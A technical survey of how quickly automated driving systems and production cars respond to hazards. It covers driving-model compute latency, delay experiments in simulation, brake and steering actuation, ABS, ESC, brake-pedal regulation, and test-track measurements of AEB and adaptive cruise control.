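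Writing takes long because the model normally produces one token at a time. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that the delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens, both for its full model and for a smaller component that also writes token by token. Models that reason at greater length are slower still. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average of 3.46 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 48 metres in that time. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 7.7 seconds for OpenEMMA, and for AutoVLA 1.1 seconds in fast mode and 10.5 seconds in slow mode. Processing images can also take up most of the delay. In *MindDrive* (2025), the network that does this accounts for about 400 of 540 milliseconds.

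Papers measure computing delay from different starting points. *SV-WAM* (2026) starts timing with images that other software has already prepared. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports an "end-to-end" time that excludes perception, because timing starts with a finished description of the map and the surrounding road users.

| System | Delay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (Liu and colleagues) | 74 ms average, 203 ms worst | Sensor data to control command |
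| Autoware (Liu and colleagues) | 102 ms average, 210 ms worst | Sensor data to control command |
| Student racing car (Amaritei and colleagues) | 277 ms | Software stack, no breakdown |
| Sony Honda computer | 296 ms average | Camera exposure to plan |
| *SV-WAM* | 326 ms for its two main steps | Prepared images to trajectory |
| *MindDrive* | 540 ms average | Running the model |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (Li and colleagues) | 717 ms on a workstation, 3,770 ms on a Jetson Thor | Running the model |
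| *FactorDrive* | 3,460 ms average | Running the model |

The hardware differs from row to row, so small differences in delay mean little. None of these figures comes from a robotaxi carrying passengers, or from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. They still show that a machine is not necessarily quicker than a person. Waymo's formula predicts that an attentive driver responds to a sudden surprise in 0.63 seconds, including the movement of the foot. Alpamayo 1.5 takes longer than that on a workstation, not counting the wait for a frame or for the brakes.

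### Experiments with added delay

Two research groups used the CARLA simulator to measure how much delay their own driving software could tolerate. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested a network that turns a single camera image and the car's speed directly into steering, accelerator and brake commands. They ran each configuration 12 times, on four routes with three levels of traffic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested a planner from the company Hello Robotaxi on 220 routes, three times each. Their driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

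| Added delay | Routes completed (Weng and Yun) | Driving score (Wang and colleagues) | Successful routes (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 92–100% | 80.3 | 56% |
| 100 ms | 92–100% | 75.6 | 52% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | – | – |
| 500 ms | – | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 ms | – | 11.3 | 1% |

Weng and Yun report that collisions increase sharply at a computing delay of about 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the car collided in 83 to 100 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues found a more gradual decline in performance, and their planner still finished some routes successfully with a delay of 500 milliseconds.

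Both groups made the effective delay longer than its nominal value. The car kept applying the old command while it waited for a new one, and the next decision began only when the previous one had taken effect. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the car therefore acted on images between 200 and 400 milliseconds old. The experiments measured the combined effect of deciding late and deciding less often. A pipelined computer with the same delay would issue new commands more frequently.

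Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A driving score can stay fairly high when a car covers most of a route and then fails, and by the stricter count of successful routes, Wang and colleagues lost 70 percent of their successes at 500 milliseconds. The software probably matters more. A simple model of steering shows how a delay can cause a sudden collapse. Let e be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the steering removes this error at a rate k, based on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

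de/dt = −k · e(t − τ)

The car settles in its lane only if kτ is less than π/2. Above that limit, it keeps correcting an error that it has already removed, and swings further to each side every time. If k is 8 per second, the delay τ must be less than about 0.2 seconds. If k is 2 per second, τ can be almost 0.8 seconds.

A network that responds only to the latest image cannot account for how the car has moved since that image was taken. The planner from Wang and colleagues uses several seconds of past images, is trained to predict the next two seconds, and produces a four-second trajectory. Steering toward points further ahead corrects errors more gently, which corresponds to a smaller k. This is a plausible explanation for the planner's greater tolerance of delay, but neither experiment varied the amount of prediction while keeping everything else the same.

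### Prediction as compensation for delay

People can drive with delays that would have made every run in the first experiment fail, because most of their actions anticipate what will happen rather than respond to something new. A driver approaching a bend, for example, starts turning the wheel based on where the car will be in a second. Response time matters when something contradicts the driver's expectations.

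Software can do the same. It has the car's speed and its own recent commands, so it can calculate where the car will be when the next command takes effect. It can also predict where other road users will be by assuming they keep their present speed, as the Sony Honda software does over shorter intervals when it combines sensor data. If the vehicle ahead begins to brake at 8 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 4τ² metres after τ seconds, so the error grows with the square of the delay.

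| Delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Error in predicted position of a vehicle that starts braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 4.0 m |

The Sony Honda computer works with a view of the street that is about 300 milliseconds old, and it plans a trajectory five seconds ahead. The sharp drop in performance at 150 milliseconds therefore applies to one kind of network, not to automated driving in general. But prediction doesn't help with the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, because the planner has nothing to extrapolate until it receives data showing her. During that delay, the car travels the full distance in the middle column.

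### Racing at human reaction times

Racing tests more directly how much of a machine's advantage comes from speed. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe building Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that learned a realistic PlayStation racing game by trial and error. In July 2021, it beat three of the world's best players in time trials. On the Maggiore track, its lap of 114.249 seconds was about 0.2 seconds faster than its opponent's.

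The program normally responds in 23 to 30 milliseconds, whereas a commonly quoted figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. Wurman and colleagues therefore delayed its perception by 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, retraining it from scratch for each delay. All three versions still set superhuman lap times on Maggiore. They also tested between 5 and 60 decisions a second and found little gain above 10.

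The program evidently did not need fast reactions to beat people at this task, though they may have widened its margin. Its other advantages included a precise map of roughly the next six seconds of track, exact values for its speed and for each tyre's load and slip, and days of practice on many simulated cars at once. Retraining let it learn to allow for the delay, whereas the two CARLA experiments added delay to networks that had learned to drive without it.

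A car in a time trial meets almost no surprises because it is alone on a track that never changes. The test shows that a system with a delay of a quarter of a second can still control a car at the limit of its grip, but not how the same delay would affect its response when someone steps into the road. The human figure of 200 to 250 milliseconds is also for simple reactions, not for driving in traffic.

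Real automated racing cars have been catching up with human drivers, probably for reasons that have little to do with reaction time. In the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League event, in 2024, the best automated car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, according to Amaritei and colleagues. A season later, the gap was 1.5 seconds. In a German student competition, cars drive round two marked circles as fast as they can. The three best automated cars took 70 percent longer than the three best human drivers in 2019 and 6.6 percent longer in 2025. Amaritei and colleagues read the recent results as a sign that the gap in response latency has closed too. But nothing unexpected happens on those circles, so better control of the steering and tyres could explain all the improvement.

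### Larger models and faster models

A larger network or a sharper image can help the software recognise more, but it usually takes longer to process. Whether this makes the car safer depends on the hazard. Suppose a larger model adds 0.2 seconds to the car's half-second response, but recognises a pedestrian on an open road 10 metres further away. At 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres during the added delay, so it starts braking 7.2 metres earlier overall. If she steps out from behind the van 15 metres ahead, both models can recognise her immediately, so the larger one only adds delay, and the car hits her at 37 km/h instead of 29.

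Weng and Yun measured a version of this trade-off by varying image size. Reducing an image to 75 percent of its width and height leaves 56 percent of the pixels, and the computation falls roughly in proportion. The smaller images hardly affected lane keeping but led to many more red-light violations, since a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. They then used full-size images near traffic lights and small ones elsewhere. In one set of runs with delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds, this method led to 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when all the images were small. The method requires knowing where the lights are, which a map could provide. However, the system switched to full-size images only 5 metres before a light, and a car at 50 km/h needs 12 metres for braking alone.

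More computation doesn't always improve driving. *MindDrive* reports a driving score of 78.0 with a delay of 540 milliseconds, compared with 77.7 and about 1,106 milliseconds for an earlier model, ORION. Engineers can also remove unnecessary computation from an existing model. Li and colleagues cut Alpamayo's delay on the workstation from 717 to 151 milliseconds. The model had already processed three of every four input images at the previous step, so the team reused those results. A small model drafted several tokens at once for the large one to check, and the trajectory component skipped half of its refinement steps. Storing most of the model's numbers at lower precision saved a little more time.

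The average error of a single predicted trajectory fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres, but the error of the best of six rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, which could be due to chance. The faster version still took 944 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor, so the delay depends heavily on how powerful the car's computer is.

Another solution is to run a slow model alongside a fast one. In *AutoMoT*, the component that produces trajectories reuses the latest output of a reasoning component that updates less often. The delay is 37 milliseconds, not counting the age of the reused reasoning, compared with 117 when both components run at every step.

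Wang and colleagues report that their slow model, which learned to predict how a scene will develop, needs 0.94 seconds for an update, while a fast planner on a second processor takes 110 milliseconds. The slow model's output is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses it, so the planner also receives the current camera images directly. When the researchers blocked these images, the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88 to 62 percent. The fast planner can respond to a pedestrian in the road by itself, but the car still needs a second or more to respond to a hazard that only the slow model can interpret.

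Liu and colleagues gave Apollo a fast path that it uses only when time is running out. The prediction software then processes obstacles within 20 metres first, and the planner plans less far ahead. They did not shorten perception, because a shortened version might miss a pedestrian. Together with better scheduling and some advance calculation, the fast path reduced the worst delay from 203 to 124 milliseconds. These changes also prevented about 93 percent of Apollo's crashes in 329 simulated emergencies, and 61 percent of Autoware's. The emergencies all demanded a fast reaction, so the percentages would not apply to crashes in general. In 8,000 ordinary traffic scenarios, the changes caused no additional crashes, but Apollo's journeys became about 6 percent less efficient because the fast path sometimes produced a more cautious route through traffic than the full planner.

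## Control of individual brakes and steering

After the planner decides to stop for the pedestrian, the car keeps its speed until the brakes build up force. An automated vehicle sends its braking command electronically, which saves the 0.2 to 0.3 seconds that Green gives for moving a foot to the pedal. It can also command the steering and each wheel's brake separately, so it can perform some manoeuvres that a driver with one brake pedal cannot. Human drivers already benefit from much of this control, because anti-lock braking and stability control work through the same brakes.

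### From braking command to braking force

In a conventional hydraulic system, the driver's foot pushes a piston, a booster adds force, and fluid carries the pressure to the wheels, where it squeezes pads against a disc. An electro-hydraulic system keeps the fluid but pressurises it with an electric motor, so a computer can brake without the driver pressing the pedal. Electromechanical brakes replace the fluid with a motor at each wheel that presses the pads directly. In brake-by-wire cars, the pedal normally only sends an electrical signal.

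Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, reproduce tests in which a conventional brake system took 0.74 seconds to reach a pressure of 135 bar and an electro-hydraulic one took 0.35 seconds. *Variable Universe Fuzzy–Proportional-Integral-Differential-Based Braking Force Control of Electro-Mechanical Brakes* reports measurements on a vehicle for underground mines, in which the electromechanical brake reached its target force in 0.208 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the vehicle's hydraulic brake.

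If deceleration rises steadily to its full value over T seconds, the car travels about vT/2 metres further than it would with instant brakes.

| Brake | Build-up time | Target | Extra distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hydraulic | 0.74 s | 135 bar | 5.0 m |
| Electro-hydraulic | 0.35 s | 135 bar | 2.4 m |
| Mine vehicle, hydraulic | 0.37 s | 20,000 N on the pads | 2.5 m |
| Mine vehicle, electromechanical | 0.208 s | 20,000 N on the pads | 1.4 m |

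The two pairs used different targets, so only the comparison within each pair is reliable. The mine vehicle's target was a third of its maximum force. Many cars reach the limit of their tyres' grip below 135 bar, which may be why Green's estimate for an emergency stop is only 0.3 seconds.

Electro-hydraulic brakes shorten the stopping distance by 2.6 metres compared with a conventional system, whether a person or a computer applies them. In a comparison at 120 km/h that Lowe and Guvenç cite, braking takes 200 milliseconds for both the human driver and the automated car, which differ only in how soon they recognise the need to brake. Automated braking also removes the time a driver takes to move a foot to the pedal, which saves 2.8 to 4.2 metres at 50 km/h.

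A computer can also command full braking at once, while drivers often press the pedal too gently at first. A driver who brakes at 4.5 m/s² for half a second before reaching 8 m/s² needs 2.8 metres more to stop from 50 km/h than one who brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. Reacting 0.2 seconds later would add the same distance. Many cars reduce this extra distance with brake assist, which detects an unusually fast pedal press and adds the missing pressure.

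Preparing the brakes early also saves time. The mine vehicle's electromechanical brake needed about 0.09 seconds to close the gap between pads and disc. A computer can close the gap as soon as it suspects a hazard, before it has enough evidence to slow the car. This shortens the stopping distance by up to 1.3 metres at 50 km/h, and passengers notice nothing if the alarm was false. Some AEB systems do the same for human drivers.

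Fluid-free brakes are only now reaching ordinary cars. Vehicle Dynamics International's *Brembo's fluid-free Sensify system enters production for global OEM* (2026) reports that the Italian brake maker has begun series production for a large, unnamed carmaker. The supplier ZF combines electromechanical brakes with an electro-hydraulic system. Hagerty's *"Dry" Brake-by-Wire Systems Coming Soon to Light Trucks Near You* interprets this as a cautious start, because the front brakes provide most of the braking.

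### From steering command to sideways movement

In a 1977 experiment that Lowe and Guvenç describe, drivers at 60 km/h had to steer round obstacles that emerged from behind barriers. The drivers took 0.8 to 1.0 seconds to begin the manoeuvre, then turned the steering wheel by 200 to 230 degrees, at peak speeds of 700 to 900 degrees per second. At 800 degrees per second, a turn of 215 degrees takes 0.27 seconds. Steering robots used on test tracks can reach 1,800 to 2,000 degrees per second, which would cut the turn to about 0.12 seconds.

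Production steering may not respond that fast. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, sent electronic commands to the standard steering of a Mercedes-AMG sports car and found that the wheels followed about 140 milliseconds later. Moving the car 2 metres to the side at a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² then takes 0.82 seconds, however quickly the steering turned.

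Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Tesla's Cybertruck, NIO's ET9 and some versions of the Lexus RZ have it. The software can vary how far the front wheels turn for a given movement of the steering wheel. If they turned twice as far as usual, the driver in the 1977 experiment would need to turn the steering wheel only half as far and would save about 0.13 seconds. Steer-by-wire can therefore narrow the gap in response time between a person and a computer, as well as give the computer control of the steering.

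### Turning a car with its brakes

A driver's brake pedal sets how hard the whole car brakes. It gives the driver no way to brake the left wheels harder than the right, which would turn the car. Each braking force acts half the car's width, w/2, from its centre line, so a difference F between the two sides produces a turning moment

M = F · w/2

If the wheels on one side of a car brake with 4,000 newtons more force than those on the other, and its left and right wheels are 1.6 metres apart, the turning moment is 4,000 × 0.8 = 3,200 N·m. Dividing this by the car's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned, gives the angular acceleration. For a 1,500-kilogram car with a moment of inertia of 2,500 kg·m², this is 1.28 radians per second squared. If nothing opposed the rotation, the car would be rotating at 15 degrees per second after 0.2 seconds and 37 degrees per second after half a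 second. In practice, the tyres begin to resist as soon as they point away from the direction of travel.

Steering turns the car more efficiently than unequal braking. The same 4,000 newtons, applied as a sideways force on front wheels 1.2 metres ahead of the centre of gravity, would produce 4,800 N·m. Unequal braking also slows the car, here by at least 2.7 m/s², and its turning effect depends on grip. On ice that limits deceleration to 1 m/s², the two tyres on one side of this car can produce about 750 newtons, so the largest possible moment from braking is 600 N·m.

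Motors can turn a car in the same way by driving the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. *Steeringless Drifting* (2026) applies this to a car with four independently driven wheels, using torque differences instead of steering.

### Anti-lock braking

A braked tyre grips best when it turns slightly more slowly than the car is moving. Engineers describe the difference as slip,

s = (v − ωr)/v

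where ω is the wheel's rotation rate and r its radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. In the simplified brake model in *Hybrid Rebeca* (2019), grip rises until slip reaches about 0.2 and then falls.

Beyond that peak, the wheel locks quickly, and a locked front wheel can no longer steer the car. As grip falls, the road turns the wheel less strongly while the brake keeps slowing it, so slip grows. At 50 km/h, a wheel with a radius of 0.3 metres and a slip of 0.2 turns at 37 radians per second. If the brake's torque exceeds the road's by 300 N·m and the wheel's moment of inertia is 1 kg·m², the wheel stops turning in 0.12 seconds.

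Anti-lock braking (ABS) keeps the wheels from locking. A sensor measures each wheel's speed, and a controller estimates slip and releases that wheel's brake when slip is too high. The wheel speeds up, grip recovers, and the controller applies the brake again. This cycle repeats several times a second, separately for each wheel. A driver who pumps the pedal works more slowly and releases all four brakes together.

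ABS reduces crashes less than this advantage in control suggests. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), an evaluation for NHTSA, Kahane and Dang found that ABS reduced non-fatal crashes by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with ABS hit fewer pedestrians and, on wet roads, fewer other vehicles, but they ran off the road more often. One possible reason is that drivers who can still steer while braking hard sometimes steer off the road, though crash records alone can't establish this.

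### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares how fast the car is rotating with how fast the driver is asking it to rotate. For gentle turns, the requested rotation rate is approximately

r = vδ/L

where δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians and L is the distance between the axles. At 72 km/h, with the front wheels turned by 1.5 degrees and axles 2.7 metres apart, the car should rotate at about 11 degrees per second.

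If the rotation sensor measures 20 degrees per second, the rear of the car is sliding outward. ESC then brakes the outer front wheel, which creates a moment against the spin. If the sensor measures only 5 degrees per second, the front is sliding and the car is turning too little, so ESC usually brakes the inner rear wheel to turn it more. The controller repeats the comparison many times a second and often acts before the driver notices a skid. Near the limit of grip, the controller needs a more complete model than simple steering geometry, which holds only up to about half the sideways acceleration that friction allows, according to a criterion that Lowe and Guvenç cite.

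ESC has a much clearer effect on deaths than ABS. In *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2010), Charles Farmer of the IIHS compared vehicles that had ESC as standard with similar versions without it. Vehicles with ESC had a 33 percent lower risk of involvement in a fatal crash. The risk was 49 percent lower for single-vehicle crashes, where loss of control is common, and 20 percent lower for multiple-vehicle crashes.

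Farmer's result is good evidence that computer control of individual brakes saves lives. But ESC responds only to vehicle-state signals, not to pedestrians or the road ahead, and people were driving in Farmer's study. American rules have required ESC on all new light vehicles since the 2012 model year, so automated vehicles cannot add this reduction in deaths to what human drivers already have. Heavy vehicles have followed more slowly. In *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), the car and truck regulators, NHTSA and FMCSA, proposed extending ESC to nearly all of them.

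### The friction circle

Braking and steering draw on the same grip. If a tyre presses on the road with a force N and the friction coefficient is μ, its braking force Fₓ and sideways force Fᵧ must satisfy

Fₓ² + Fᵧ² ≤ (μN)²

On a graph of the two forces, this limit is a circle. A car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction and uses all of it for braking has nothing left for steering. If it brakes at 7.2 m/s² instead, it has

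√(8² − 7.2²) = 3.5 m/s²

available sideways. Giving up a tenth of the braking frees 44 percent of the maximum sideways force.

A computer can calculate how to divide each tyre's grip between braking and steering, and adjust the division as weight shifts to the front under braking. A driver has to judge it using one pedal and a steering wheel, usually without ever having practised at the limit of grip. ABS keeps the brakes from using up all the grip, but it doesn't choose the best division for a particular swerve.

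### Stopping or swerving

A car that brakes at a needs v²/2a metres to stop. If it swerves instead, with a constant sideways acceleration b, it moves a distance s to the side in √(2s/b) seconds and travels v√(2s/b) metres forward in that time. The two distances are equal when

v = 2a√(2s/b)

With braking at 8 m/s² and a 2-metre sidestep at 6 m/s², a car needs less distance to stop than to swerve at speeds below 13.1 m/s (47 km/h), and more at higher speeds. The distance covered before the car responds is the same in both cases if braking and steering begin equally soon.

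This calculation overstates the advantage of swerving, because the car is still moving sideways at 4.9 m/s after it has shifted 2 metres. Straightening out at the same acceleration carries it another 2 metres sideways. If only 2 metres are free, the car has to start straightening after the first metre, and the crossover speed rises to 67 km/h.

| Speed | Stopping | Sidestep of 2 m, still moving sideways | Sidestep ending within 2 m |
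|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.8 m | 9.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.3 m | 16.0 m |
| 70 km/h | 23.6 m | 15.9 m | 22.5 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 22.7 m | 32.1 m |

Swerving around the pedestrian beside the van is harder still, because the car has to move away from the van, toward the middle of the road, and she is walking the same way. If she continues at 1.5 m/s, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 15.3 metres to swerve clear of her, and stopping takes less distance than swerving at speeds up to 64 km/h. Braking also lowers the impact speed if it fails to prevent the collision, whereas a car that swerves too late without braking hits her at nearly full speed.

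Combining braking and steering can work better than either alone. If the tyres allow 8 m/s² in total, a 6 m/s² swerve leaves 5.3 m/s² for braking. From 50 km/h, the car then moves 2 metres aside within 9.6 metres, instead of 11.3 without braking, and slows to 34 km/h. At this speed, precise control of brakes and steering needs 2.5 metres less than braking to a stop, close to the distance an automated system saves by not having to move a foot to the brake pedal. The gain disappears if there is no room beside the pedestrian.

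The car therefore has to detect what is beside it before it swerves. Many of the drivers in the 1977 experiment kept their eyes on the obstacle, whereas an automated vehicle's sensors also cover the next lane. But the software still has to identify a cyclist there and predict where an oncoming car will go, as the drivers in Johnson's simulator had to.

### Automated driving at the limit of grip

Researchers at Stanford University used automated control to drift MARTY, a converted DeLorean with a separate electric motor for each rear wheel, round a figure of eight. The car stayed within 1.4 metres of the planned path while its rear tyres slid continuously. Expert drivers use drifting to keep control when the rear tyres have lost grip, a state that ESC tries to prevent.

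Werner and colleagues wanted to do the same in a production Mercedes, which had slower actuators. Its engine torque lagged commands by about 280 milliseconds, twice the steering delay, and its rear wheels could not be controlled separately. In simulation, the Stanford method produced violent swings once actuator delay exceeded 95 milliseconds. The team added software that predicts the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead, using the commands already on their way to the actuators. In tests on a real car with the prediction turned off, the swings grew until the car spun. Turning the prediction on stopped the swings.

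The Mercedes used the prediction and a small amount of automatic braking to drift round a figure of eight at 45 to 52 km/h on partly wet asphalt. It stayed within 1.1 metres of its path despite delays that would add several metres to an emergency stop.

A swerve in traffic is harder than the test by Werner and colleagues, who planned the path in advance and measured the car's position with an expensive satellite and motion-sensing unit. An error of 1.1 metres would also take a 1.9-metre-wide car out of a 3.5-metre lane. The researchers say that the tyre model and the friction estimate still limit performance. An emergency swerve depends on both, often on a road surface the car has only just reached.

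### Drivers with electronic help

Few people in recent cars brake and steer without help, so comparing an automated vehicle with an unaided driver exaggerates what automation adds.

| Task | Driver without electronic aids | Driver of a well-equipped new car | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start braking | Foot | Foot or AEB | Electronic command |
| Reach full braking | Pedal force | Brake assist or AEB | Electronic command |
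| Prevent locked wheels | Pumping the pedal | ABS | ABS |
| Correct a skid | Steering | ESC | ESC and planned steering |
| Swerve round a hazard | Hands | Hands, sometimes with steering assistance | Planned braking and steering |

The columns differ most in the last row. In a fair test of the automated system's actuators, the human driver would therefore have the same tyres, brakes, ABS, ESC and AEB. A comparison with all cars on the road mixes the benefit of automation with the benefit of a newer car.

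The standard set by assisted drivers is also changing. Many cars already have AEB, but its performance varies. An American rule will require all new light vehicles to have AEB that meets stricter tests, including at night. NHTSA has proposed delaying the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### When an actuator fails

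In most cars with a brake pedal, the driver's foot can still push fluid to the brakes if the booster or electronics fail. A vehicle without a pedal needs a second system that can stop it on its own, such as an electric parking brake. *Anti-lock Brake System for Integrated Electric Parking Brake Actuator* (2018) presents anti-lock control for a parking brake that takes over when the hydraulic brakes fail. Parking brakes usually act only on the rear wheels, which carry less weight during braking. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², the car would need 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 12.1, so it should slow down and pull over as soon as it detects the failure.

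Two systems protect against failure only if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being unavailable when the car needs it. If their failures are independent, both will be unavailable once in 10 billion times. If 1 percent of failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both will be unavailable about once in 10 million times, a thousand times as often. Designers therefore duplicate batteries, wiring and controllers as well as motors. AutoTechInsight's *Knorr-Bremse plans series production for Level 4 redundant braking system in 2027* reports one such system for driverless trucks.

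Steer-by-wire cars need similar duplication because they have no steering shaft as a backup. Braking the left and right wheels unequally could provide some emergency steering, but it slows the car and works poorly on ice.

### Brake tests for cars without pedals

The American standard for light-vehicle brakes dates from 1995 and was written for foot-operated brakes. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) lists Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox among those that would benefit. The existing requirements apply until a final rule takes effect (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), though manufacturers can apply for exemptions.

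NHTSA's proposal would leave the required stopping distances unchanged. With cold brakes, a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, an average deceleration of 5.5 m/s². Modern cars on dry asphalt brake much harder. For a car with a pedal, the measurement starts when force reaches the pedal. For one without, it would start when the automated system transmits its electronic command, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That command would have to come from a system on board the vehicle. Both measurements include the brake build-up time but exclude the driver's foot movement, so a robotaxi would gain no advantage in the test from eliminating that movement.

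The engineer Ganesh Shete, writing in Automotive Testing Technology International (2026), identifies two open problems. The industry has not agreed which electronic signal corresponds to a driver's hardest press on the brake pedal, so NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify it. NHTSA's proposal also leaves open whether the software may raise the pressure during a test to compensate for hot, fading brakes. Testing with this compensation would measure the car as it operates on the road, while switching it off would show how much the brakes themselves had weakened.

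Shete also notes that the test covers only whether the car can stop after a command, not whether the software issues that command in time. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

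## Test-track measurements of production cars

Shete describes a brake test in which timing starts when the car issues a braking command. If engineers instead start timing when a dummy pedestrian comes into view, the result also includes the time for sensing, fusion, computing and the decision to brake. They need only a car, a dummy and an accurate record of the car's motion, without access to the software.

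### Automatic emergency braking in ten cars

Collision investigators sometimes need to know whether the driver or the car braked first. To help them, Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, measured AEB response times in ten cars built between 2019 and 2022. Taylor hired the cars and tested them without recalibrating their sensors. Each car approached at 32 or 48 km/h, and the test driver never touched the brake pedal. A dummy with moving legs, the size of an average man, emerged from behind an opaque fence at 5 km/h, much like the pedestrian behind the parked van.

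Timing started when half of the dummy was visible, 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before the car would have hit it. Timing stopped when the car reached full deceleration, so the measured time includes brake build-up. In the 195 runs in which the car braked, the median time was 1.17 seconds. The times ranged from 0.76 to 1.97 seconds, with a tenth below 0.88 seconds and a tenth above 1.50.

These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with drivers' reaction times. The cars typically lost 2.9 km/h before reaching full deceleration. If deceleration rises steadily to 8 m/s², a car takes 0.2 seconds to lose that speed, so braking began after about 0.97 seconds. In the experiments that Savolainen and colleagues list, drivers surprised by an object on a test track took 0.99 seconds on average, and drivers in their own cars took 1.51 seconds. The typical AEB system therefore reacted about as quickly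 as an alert driver on a test track, but later than the 0.63 seconds that Waymo's formula gives for a sudden surprise.

At 50 km/h, an AEB car with the median result would stop in 26.9 metres, roughly midway between the machine with a half-second delay (19.0 metres) and the driver with a 1.5-second delay (32.9 metres). If a pedestrian appeared 25 metres ahead, the AEB car would hit her at 20 km/h, half the driver's impact speed. A car with the quickest result would stop in about 21 metres, and one with the slowest in about 38.

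The BMW iX averaged 0.87 seconds and the Volkswagen Golf 1.63. In some of the Golf's runs, full braking came more than 1.8 seconds after the dummy was half visible, too late to make much difference. Taylor found no trend separating the three cars that used only a camera from the seven that also had radar. This comparison is a weak test of sensor fusion because all the runs took place in dry daylight, when a camera works best.

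In another 12 runs, the car did not brake. The Land Rover Discovery Sport failed to respond in 4 of 19 runs, and the Golf accounted for the other 8 failures. Taylor gives the Golf an activation rate of 52.9 percent, but the listed results imply 17 activations in 25 runs, or 68 percent. A badly calibrated camera, for example after a windscreen replacement, could explain the failures. Counting them as very slow responses raises the 90th percentile response time from 1.50 to about 1.65 seconds. The 99th percentile is undefined because the car failed to brake in 6 percent of runs.

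### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead. Many traffic simulations assumed that ACC responds instantly, since its sensors continuously measure the speed of the vehicle ahead. *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on 11 commercial systems. The researchers drove cars in a line, had the first one slow down, and recorded how the others followed. For each following car, they looked for the delay at which its acceleration best matched the earlier speed difference between it and the car ahead.

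Seven cars on Italian motorways had minimum response times of 1.6 to 2.0 seconds. On a Swedish proving ground, typical response times were 1.9 seconds for a Tesla Model 3, 2.0 for a Mercedes A-Class, 2.6 for an Audi A6 and 2.7 for a BMW X5. *First Observations about Response Times and Connectivity in a Vehicles Platooning Experiment*, by Lanaud, Ladino and Buisson, cites literature that puts the response time of human drivers following another car at about 1.2 seconds. The paper's own average for ACC was 2.78 seconds, but it comes from only 24 events in cars fitted with a research control system.

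The measured delay depends greatly on the method. In *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the time between the leading car beginning to slow and the ACC car doing so. In 93 cases with one electric model on public roads, the delay averaged 1.33 seconds with a short gap setting and 1.44 seconds with a longer one.

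| Study | Cars | Response time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis and colleagues | Seven models, motorway | 1.6–2.0 s minimum | Best match between speed difference and acceleration |
| Makridis and colleagues | Four models, proving ground | 1.9–2.7 s | Best match between speed difference and acceleration |
| Li and colleagues | One model, public roads | 1.33–1.44 s average | Start of slowing, leader to follower |
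| Lanaud and colleagues | Research system, test track | 2.78 s average | Detected speed change, leader to follower |

If a car starts braking early but increases its deceleration gradually, matching whole acceleration curves gives a longer delay than timing the first movement. Even when timed to the first movement, commercial ACC reacted no faster than a person.

None of these results comes from an emergency. ACC is designed for comfort, and a car that reacted every time the car ahead braked lightly would be unpleasant to ride in. Makridis and colleagues recommend using AEB response times for questions of safety. Like people, ACC responds faster when the car ahead brakes harder. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each additional 1 m/s² of braking shortened the response time by about a quarter of a second.

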